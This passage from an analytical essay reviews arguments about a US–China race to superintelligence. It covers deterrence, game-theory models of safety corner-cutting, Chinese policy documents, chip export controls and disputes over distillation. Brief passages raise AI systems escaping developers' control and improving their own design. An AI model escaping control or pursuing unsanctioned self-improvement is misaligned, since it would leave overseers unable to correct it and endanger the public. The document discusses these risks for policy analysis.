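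Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remain undecided about MAIM. A few years of deterrence could give governments time to negotiate and researchers time to make AI safer. But hostility might prevent negotiations, and each side would want AI that was good at defeating the other, which could encourage the power-seeking that safety researchers fear.

### If AI cannot undo nuclear deterrence

Both MAIM and *The Manhattan Trap* depend on the idea that ASI might be decisive. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the main challenge to that idea. He argues that no AI could safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, and he also doubts that a huge economic lead would make much difference. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

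Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which the stronger side could throw the weaker one. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI could make the United States much stronger without making it care more than China does about Taiwan.

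He also suggests that any intelligence would have limits. If a general chooses between two routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the choice beforehand, because it lacks the information. A brilliant weapon design is useless until people or machines build the factories to produce it.

If Fearon is right, a state has much less reason to race to ASI, and its rivals have much less reason to attack it for trying. But even if ASI could do almost anything, he writes, racing to get it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Here he agrees with Katzke and Futerman. Together, their arguments suggest that ASI would be either too dangerous to race for or not valuable enough to justify a race.

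But AI that could never disarm China might still help the United States win a conventional battle over an island or protect its power grid. Fearon accepts that early users of AI might be able to seize or hold marginal territory. A government might reasonably race for advantages of that size. Katzke and Futerman give no reason to think this would be self-defeating, since its rival would have less cause to start a desperate war.

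Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare is a real danger. They compare people asking whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their argument is a reason not to rule out a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that one is likely. It also makes planning difficult, since a government that can't rule out any ASI ability has no basis for choosing one precaution over another.

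Fearon says he has no considered view on AI as a threat in its own right. An AI system could escape its developers' control and do great harm without locating a nuclear submarine. His chapter therefore answers the fear of a rival's victory much better than the fear of losing control, which is still a reason for caution even where his argument removes a reason to race.

### Whether governments would reason this way

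Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single person who wants to survive. This makes little difference for war and loss of control, because either could kill the country's leaders along with everyone else. But a leader who controlled an ASI would gain the power that citizens lost. Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to want AI that serves their own interests. A leader who prefers that power to mutual restraint faces a prisoner's dilemma, even though the country faces a trust dilemma.

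This weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement would need little enforcement because nobody would want to break it. Leaders who stood to gain personally might strongly want to break it. The agreement would then need penalties that hurt them as well as their countries, or legislatures and courts strong enough to stop them.

Leaders may also rank the dangers differently. When scientists considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Others in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". According to Rendall and colleagues, Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials who shared the second view might accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. Such officials would not be making a mistake in logic, so showing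 them the payoff tables would not change their minds.

Many officials may not believe in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction until they see clear evidence, and Trump has already called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, because officials have little reason to bomb a data centre to stop something they think is impossible. It also makes them less careful about losing control of AI. They would not deliberately race to superintelligence, but they might push companies to develop AI quickly for ordinary commercial and military reasons, and the companies could reach superintelligence anyway.

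Deterrence would be especially fragile if only one government believed in superintelligence. Beijing might see an American AI program as a bid for world domination, while Washington regarded it as industrial policy and didn't take Beijing's warnings seriously. Persuading the doubters would make them more cautious about their own AI but also give them a new reason to fear their rival's.

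## When restraint pays better than racing, according to formal models

Katzke and Futerman, like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, chose the numbers in their payoff tables to illustrate an argument. Other researchers calculate the payoffs from more basic assumptions, such as how far ahead one state is, how much it would gain by winning and how much risk it would take by hurrying. The calculations can't show that the assumptions are true, but they do show which ones change the answer. Most of these researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

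### Why rivals cut corners

Several later models build on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

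A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In the simplest case, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the safety level *s*, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting another team win. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, and its chance of winning is about 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Safety falls as teams are added, because each team's shortcuts are less likely to be the ones that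 cause a disaster, and as enmity grows, because winning becomes more valuable.

The table gives the probability of disaster when μ is 1.5, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

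Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. If every team knows everything, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because any more caution would let the second team overtake it.

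The bottom row shows one exception, which is that full knowledge can be slightly safer than private knowledge when enmity is lower. Another is that extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them. Where enmity is high, they would also consider keeping capabilities secret, though they note that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their model has two limits that matter for governments. It lets a team choose complete safety but not drop out of the race. It also leaves out any team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

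### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In that model the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number, *m*, sets how much the result depends on performance rather than luck. If one state's performance is 0.1 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 52 per cent when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 10 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50.

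More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety increases the chance of winning by more. The early history of the atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody knew whether extra effort would produce a weapon, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had much better estimates. The United States then spent heavily on the bomb and went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of its physicists, still feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

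Better information about a rival can make competition safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the laggard can see that shortcuts won't be enough, but they cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on *m*. In a simulation with high enmity, making both sides' capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. At an *m* of about 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

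The missile gap is poor evidence that information stops a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it as an example of the danger of secrecy, arguing that the Soviet Union might have prevented a race by giving a credible account of its missiles. But by their own figures, the United States had only 40 long-range missiles when it learned the truth in 1961, and most of the build-up described earlier came afterwards. The space race fits the model better. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but he learned from the launch of Sputnik that the Soviet Union was ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

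Public tests of AI models give Washington and Beijing a rough idea of the gap between them. In this formal model, knowing the gap is useful while the effect of extra effort remains uncertain, but becomes more dangerous as the route to AGI becomes clearer. This is a problem for Kreps's argument that transparency would make the race more stable. It is less of a problem for verification, because confirming that a rival has stopped doesn't necessarily reveal how close it is to success, though inspectors might learn both.

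The danger also grows if the losing state's work can cause a disaster, for instance because each test of the technology is risky. A state then benefits less from its own precautions, since its rival may cause the disaster anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. Since 1985, states have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, because a country keeps more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

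In the model, if autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, a democracy takes more risks against an autocracy than against another democracy. The assumption about autocracies rests on evidence that democracies take more care to limit military casualties, which is only an indirect guide to how governments would treat AI.

### When the prisoner's dilemma dissolves

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents the RAND model mentioned earlier. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by taking fewer precautions. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates,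 both lose *c* because of the extra danger.

If its rival is cautious, a country that accelerates therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger and a trust dilemma if the loss is larger. In a trust dilemma, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 per cent, and being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the gain is 2.4. If the loss from the extra danger is 1, both countries race. If the loss is 6, each will hold back if it believes the chance of its rival holding back is greater than the gain divided by the loss, which is 40 per cent. If the loss is 24, the threshold falls to 10 per cent.

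A country that is sure its rival will race should race too, however large the danger *c* is. Once the rival races, both countries face *c* in full, so holding back doesn't reduce the danger and makes losing more likely. This follows from the assumption that two racers are no more dangerous than one, which Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations. If a second racer added more than 2.4 to *c* in this example, a country would do better to hold back even against a racing rival.

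Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds and ends when somebody builds AGI. In each round, both countries earn something from the weaker AI they already have. If the extra danger counts as a loss of 1, racing alone still brings a net gain of 1.4 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable when a cautious country earns at least 0.16 more per round than it would by racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 1.4 more. Both conditions may be hard to meet, since companies race partly to earn more now.

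Mutual caution is easier to sustain if each country threatens to race for ever once the other races. If AGI is sufficiently unlikely in each round, this threat can work as long as both countries are better off when both are cautious than when both race. Each country must also be able to detect cheating. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out, so an agreement would be easier to sustain if the countries made it early.

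### Four worlds in the model by Roussel and colleagues

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., May 2026) argues that a moratorium on ASI could be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

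The paper keeps the rule that the winner's safety level determines whether there is a disaster. It also represents the harm from losing control as a separate quantity with no upper limit, whereas Armstrong and colleagues gave every disaster a payoff of 0. The model has five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between front-runner and laggard | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
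| *W* | Winner's advantage | From 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything) |
| *C* | Cost of losing control, relative to a safe win worth 1 | Can be greater than 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about the result | Near 0, the stronger side almost always wins |
| *s* | Safety level, which is also the winner's chance of avoiding catastrophe | 1 for a pausing state, 0.85 for a racing one |

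Writing *r* for the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*].

If *W* is 1, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a loss of control is worth −*C*. A *C* of 5 means a state considers the drop from defeat to loss of control five times as large as the drop from victory to defeat. A state that considers defeat as bad as loss of control has a *C* of 0.

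When both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is *F* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where exp is the exponential function, and the laggard's is *L* = 1 − *F*. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in capability. In the formulas below, *B* is this gain divided by σ. Each state has one threshold for *C* if its rival races and another if its rival pauses, and it should pause if *C* is above the one that applies.

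| | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Front-runner | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1 |
| Laggard | *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *F* − 1 | *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *F* − 1 |

The laggard's thresholds are higher because *F* is larger than *L*. The laggard has less to lose by taking risks, since it would probably lose a careful race.

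The thresholds divide situations into four worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is for both states to race. In Trust, both may pause or both may race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

### The thresholds in numbers

When *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the winner takes everything, the stronger side usually wins, and *B* is 1.5. At parity, *F* and *L* are both one half, so the two states have the same thresholds for *C*, about 1.6 if the rival pauses and 8.9 if it races. The table gives a state's payoffs for values of *C* below, between and above these thresholds.

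| *C* | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe Harmony |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does (0.57 against 0.50, and 0.28 against 0.06). In the last row, pausing is better whatever the rival does, although a state that pauses alone still does very badly. In the middle row, each state should copy the other. Between the thresholds, the trust a state needs before pausing falls quickly as *C* rises. At a *C* of 2, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause, compared with 20 per cent at a *C* of 5.

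A capability gap of 0.2 changes the result. The front-runner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and still 62 per cent of the time if it paused while the laggard raced. Both race when *C* is below about 1.35. Above that, the front-runner therefore pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard joins it only once *C* is above about 3.6.

With that gap, lack of trust is not the main obstacle at any value of *C*. The paper's formulas allow no Trust world once the gap exceeds about 0.13, because the front-runner has a good enough chance of winning safely that it no longer needs the laggard to pause. Reassurance would do little good. To stop the laggard from racing, other governments would have to change its payoffs, for example by promising it a share of the benefits.

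Such a promise would lower *W*. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also helps: with *W* still at 1, raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

### What the thresholds depend on

The 15 per cent risk from racing is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys. In one of these, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But the surveys covered advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of the extra risk a state creates by racing instead of pausing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk completely, which no survey supports.

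The same number determines how much speed a racer gains, because the boost is 1 − *s*. This gives the model some odd properties.

| Risk from racing | Threshold at parity if the rival pauses | Threshold at parity if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the model, as racing becomes riskier, two states that trust each other find it easier to pause together, as expected. But a state facing a racing rival finds it harder to pause, because the model assumes that riskier racing is also much faster. In reality, a reckless laboratory might take twice the risk and gain almost no time.

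The model compares careful development with careless development, so its "pause" is not a moratorium in the usual sense. A state that pauses at parity still has an 18 per cent chance of building ASI before a racing rival, and if both states pause, one of them builds it in complete safety. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so σ can only represent uncertainty about who will build ASI, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible.

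Suppose instead that a pausing state could not build ASI at all. With *W* = 1 at parity, pausing against a racing rival would be worth −0.15*C*, and racing would be worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. The loss-of-control term, −0.15*C*, is the same in both, so racing would be better however large *C* was. Two states that trusted each other could still agree to stop, but Safe Harmony, in which each pauses without needing to trust the other, would no longer be possible.

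Another assumption is that both governments know *C* and agree on it. If they are at parity and one thinks *C* is 10 while the other thinks it is 1, the first will pause and the second will race. The cautious government then gets −1.04 by its own reckoning, much worse than the 0.50 it would get if the other also paused. It might do better to try to change the other government's mind.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite opinion polls, including one in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. Most of this evidence predates Trump's return to office, and public concern about a danger isn't evidence of how a president would weigh it against defeat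 by China. Their broader claim that governments can change their estimates is more convincing than their claim that the estimates are rising.

The model also treats each state as one person making one choice. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real government could pause for a year and then reconsider, and that an American president has to consider elections. A party that expects to lose office in two years may care more about being ahead now than about a catastrophe in ten years. They also note that a state that loses the race might still build its own ASI, whereas in their model the danger ends when one state wins.

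### Where the models agree and conflict

All four models imply that states race less when losing would harm them less, whether that harm is called enmity, first-mover advantage or *W*. This is a good argument for offering to share the benefits of AI, provided that rivals believe the offer. Two of the models also include luck, and Roussel and colleagues' σ has the inverse effect of Emery-Xu and colleagues' *m*. In both, states take fewer risks when a small lead is less likely to decide the result. Officials who exaggerate how decisive a lead would be therefore make racing more attractive.

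The models differ on whether a large gap between rivals is safer than a small one. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead makes the leader more careful, but in the one by Roussel and colleagues, it can encourage a desperate laggard to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that the laggard will not use a risky technology until it catches up if it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Hatz, the same research found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner. American chip controls widen the gap with China, so these models leave it unclear whether the controls make a reckless Chinese programme more or less likely.

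The gap between the leader and the laggard may also affect what they can agree on. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only for gaps of a certain size.

Formal models also differ on whether repeated play helps states cooperate. Abraham and colleagues find that it can. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, models the United States and China as states that can sabotage each other, and finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. So do the chance of a breakthrough weapon and the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when it includes shared dangers that accumulate over time. Repetition gives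 states more chances to reward restraint, but also more chances to attack each other if they are able to.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) allows more gradual choices. Two companies each choose a speed of AI development between zero and one at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed speed within that range. They could stay safe by never letting AI get ahead of safety research, and the paper examines when self-interest would lead them to do so. But racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could. The faster company sets the level of danger for both, so one company's restraint does little good if the other races.

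The models disagree most about whether a worse catastrophe would deter anyone from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which formalizes the "suicide region" argument described earlier, concludes that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race, because every player bears the cost and it cancels out of the comparison between racing and holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large enough cost of catastrophe, *C*, makes both states pause even if they don't trust each other. Abraham and colleagues' model falls between the two, since a larger cost makes mutual caution stable but never persuades a state to hold back alone.

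These results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what a state achieves by holding back while its rival races. Restraint doesn't make the state safer if the rival will create the same danger anyway. It can help if a careful front-runner has a good chance of finishing first and its success would end the danger. The United States might meet the first condition now, given its lead. The second is much less certain, because a laggard could build its own ASI a year later with fewer precautions. The front-runner's care would then only have delayed the danger, unless it could persuade the laggard to stop or was willing to use force.

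## Whether the United States and China are running the same race

In formal models of the race, both states usually compete for the same prize. If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy while the United States wants to build the most capable systems first, those models fit neither country well. The United States could then lose less by slowing down at the frontier than its officials fear, because China would not be hurrying to take its place.

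Two countries are in the same race if they pursue the same goal, if each changes its behaviour because of the other, and if some of their effort goes beyond what companies would do anyway for profit. Two countries that both extend their mobile phone networks share a goal, but neither would stop if the other did. German and Japanese carmakers share a goal and respond to each other, but they do it to sell cars, so few people would call that a race between states.

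### What the Chinese government says it wants

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, set out its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025 in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. It wants smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include phones, computers, cars, robots and household appliances, so China could meet part of the target through sales of new phones. The council also wants AI to breed crops, assist doctors and keep old people company, but it sets no target for AGI or ASI.

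China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which its legislature approved in March 2026, goes slightly further by promising to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium takes the word "explore" to mean that Beijing isn't yet convinced that today's methods are the only route. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* adds that the Chinese term doesn't necessarily have the same connotations as the English "AGI".

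Most outside readers think the plan puts adoption first. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy rather than concentrating only on the frontier. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country whose AI companies were doing so well. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on robots and brain-computer interfaces, but warned that success was not guaranteed. A separate manufacturing plan, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, aims to get three to five general-purpose models widely used in factories.

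A government can still compete over adoption. The State Council wants China to "take the lead" in integrating AI into its economy, and the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* treats AI Plus as a continuation of the 2017 plan to make China a global leader by 2030. But the United States and China can both do well in this contest.

China's military goals are closer to American ones. According to the defence intelligence publisher Janes, the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. The Pentagon wants much the same things, each side plans with the other in mind, and no company would build such weapons without a government to buy them. Military AI therefore passes all three tests, even if it takes up a small share of either country's defence budget.

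China's leaders say they don't want a contest with a single winner. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that AI must always stay "under human control". He accepted that the two countries compete, but called for "a race of catching up with one another" rather than a wrestling match with a winner and a loser, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). In June, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said that AI should not become an "arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

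These statements don't show how fast China intends to go. Ten days before the summit, a reporter asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's call for a slowdown. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). He was rejecting Amodei's description of China, and he neither accepted nor ruled out a slower pace. Xi's remarks also suit a country in second place, which gains from a norm against trying to win outright. But an unnamed American official told the newspaper that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. This is one person's view, but American officials have little reason to exaggerate Beijing's caution.

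### What Chinese companies say they want

Some Chinese companies have much bolder aims than their government. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the technology group Alibaba, said that AGI was inevitable and that ASI would follow. According to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he expects three stages. In the first, AI learns from what people have written. In the second, which he thought it had reached, it uses tools to act on people's behalf. In the last, it learns directly from the physical world, builds its own training systems and improves its own design. Wu said this would speed up technological progress.

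That last stage is the recursive self-improvement that worries American researchers, but Wu was optimistic about it. He spoke about people working alongside ASI but not about how they would keep it under control, a point Xi stressed a year later.

Wu's reasons for spending were commercial. He said that AI use was doubling every two or three months, that the world might eventually have only five or six giant AI cloud services, and that Alibaba's models should become the "Android" of AI. At the same conference, Alibaba announced a partnership with Nvidia, an American company, and new data centres in Brazil, France and the Netherlands. A company leading a national effort to defeat the United States would probably choose different partners.

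DeepSeek has held the same ambition for longer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company was aiming for AGI and lacked chips rather than money. His hedge fund had paid for the work.

Chinese companies cannot ignore the state, however. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. If Xi decided that China had to reach ASI first, he could probably turn the companies' existing projects into a national one. The companies' aims therefore matter to American planners even if the Chinese government doesn't share them yet.

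### Where China is reacting to the United States

AI Plus came out a month after the White House published its AI plan, but was not a response to it. Premier Li Qiang had already announced the initiative in March 2024, and China would have reason to automate its factories even if the United States did nothing.

Chips are different. China's Five-Year Plan has a section on technological self-reliance and calls for "extraordinary measures", according to Trivium China. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that Chinese leaders have been pressing AI companies to use domestic hardware. Alibaba has designed its own AI chips and, according to Geopolitechs, was due to supply about 72 per cent of the chips in a data centre under construction in the western province of Qinghai.

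Chinese companies would not choose domestic chips on commercial grounds alone, since Nvidia's chips are better and most software already runs on them. They might want a second supplier, but a government that tells them to buy the weaker product is putting independence from the United States ahead of their commercial interests. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from establishing a "tech chokepoint" over it.

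### American money and American controls

The largest American effort comes from companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital investment in 2026, according to figures that the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Alibaba (2025) put its programme at 380 billion yuan, or $53 billion, over three years, and said it would spend more than that. On these figures, each American company planned to invest, on average, about ten times as much per year as Alibaba. Some of the American money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but that would not close a gap of this size.

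Spending on this scale isn't good evidence of a race between states. The four companies compete for the same customers, and each would lose business to the others if it ran short of computing power. They would have most of the same reasons to build even if China had no AI industry.

The government also has an AI project of its own. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a shared AI platform called the Genesis Mission, and the order compared the project's urgency to the Manhattan Project's. The platform is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials, and the order does not direct anyone to build a superintelligence.

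Export controls are much clearer evidence of rivalry, because they cost American companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier limits. The government imposed the restriction because of what China might do with the chips. No commercial motive explains why it would stop one of the country's most valuable companies from selling to willing customers.

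The Trump administration then partly reversed itself. It allowed H20 sales again within months, and in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

Whether the H200 sales are evidence against a race, as Rendall and colleagues argue, depends on what Washington is trying to win. If the aim is to reach ASI first and computing power decides the result, selling H200s to China is a serious mistake. If the aim is for the rest of the world to depend on American technology, as the 2025 action plan proposed, selling them helps the United States win. The administration has pursued both aims, with controls that fit the first and licences that fit the second.

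China's response is just as hard to reconcile with a sprint to ASI. A government that wanted ASI as soon as possible, and whose companies lacked chips, should want every H200 it could get. Beijing has instead accepted slower progress now in return for a supply that Washington can't cut off. That makes sense for a country that expects the rivalry to last for decades.

### The dispute over copying

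American officials say that Chinese companies keep up by copying. The usual method is distillation, in which a developer puts large numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission.

The Commission's bulletin names Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai among the Chinese laboratories accused of large-scale distillation. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing from American AI laboratories "on an industrial scale". China's foreign ministry replied that there was no evidence for the claim (Zhou, 2026, *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*). In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly warned of "aggressive, malicious"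 efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the warning groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

The two governments are partly addressing different questions. Chinese companies could have lacked permission to use distillation on Claude even though the technique is common, and some could have broken the rules without Beijing telling them to. The Commission notes that Chinese leaders have put less pressure on companies over how they train their models than over which chips they use. This looks more like tolerance than a state campaign.

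Copying American models helps Chinese laboratories keep up more than it helps them take the lead, because distillation needs a stronger model to learn from. A laboratory that relied on it could stay a few months behind indefinitely without being able to pass the leader. But it could also spend the money and time it saved on its own ideas, so American companies can't assume that a rival that copies today will always do so.

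### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by seven months. It combines results from many tests into a single scale of ability, then counts the months between an American model reaching a given score and the first Chinese model matching it. The widest gap since 2023 was 14 months.

This comparison covers only models that companies have released. A laboratory in either country that tests a new model for three months before releasing it is further ahead than its released models indicate. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have also been open-weight, while the leading American ones have been closed, so it is hard to separate a gap between the countries from a gap between open and closed models. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a change in the gap in ability. If models start improving twice as fast, a steady seven-month lag means twice as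 large a difference.

A simpler measure is how many of the best models each country has made. According to Caixin, Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 10 March 2026. The count shows that China has several strong laboratories, but not whether any of their models ranked near the top.

An average across many tests can also hide the gap that matters most to a defence ministry. If a Chinese model matched American ones at mathematics but was a year behind at finding flaws in software, the average would make China look more dangerous in cyber conflict than it was. An average could just as easily understate the danger. Distillation makes the problem worse, because a model trained on another's answers may do well on familiar kinds of questions but badly on long tasks that require recovering from its own mistakes.

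A short lag could mean that China is racing to be first or that its companies are content to follow closely and sell similar products for less, so none of these figures shows what China is trying to do.

### Three readings of the evidence

On one reading, the two countries are competing mainly over the adoption of AI. This fits China's published plans very well, as well as the American wish to have other countries build on American chips and models. Business Today draws a sharper contrast, with Washington focused on its lead and Beijing publicly emphasising oversight, but it is comparing what the two leaders said at a summit, and the countries' economic plans have more in common than those remarks. The adoption reading can't explain why Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about AGI and ASI, or why Washington cares so much about the chips used to train the largest models.

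Another interpretation is that companies, but not governments, are racing to build ASI. This would explain Wu's roadmap, the absence of any known state project to build ASI in either country, and why American laboratories hurry even when no Chinese company is close behind them. Its weakness is that governments help the companies. The US government speeds up permits for data centres, and China's State Council supports work on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These clusters could be useful for training an ASI whether or not anyone in Beijing intends that.

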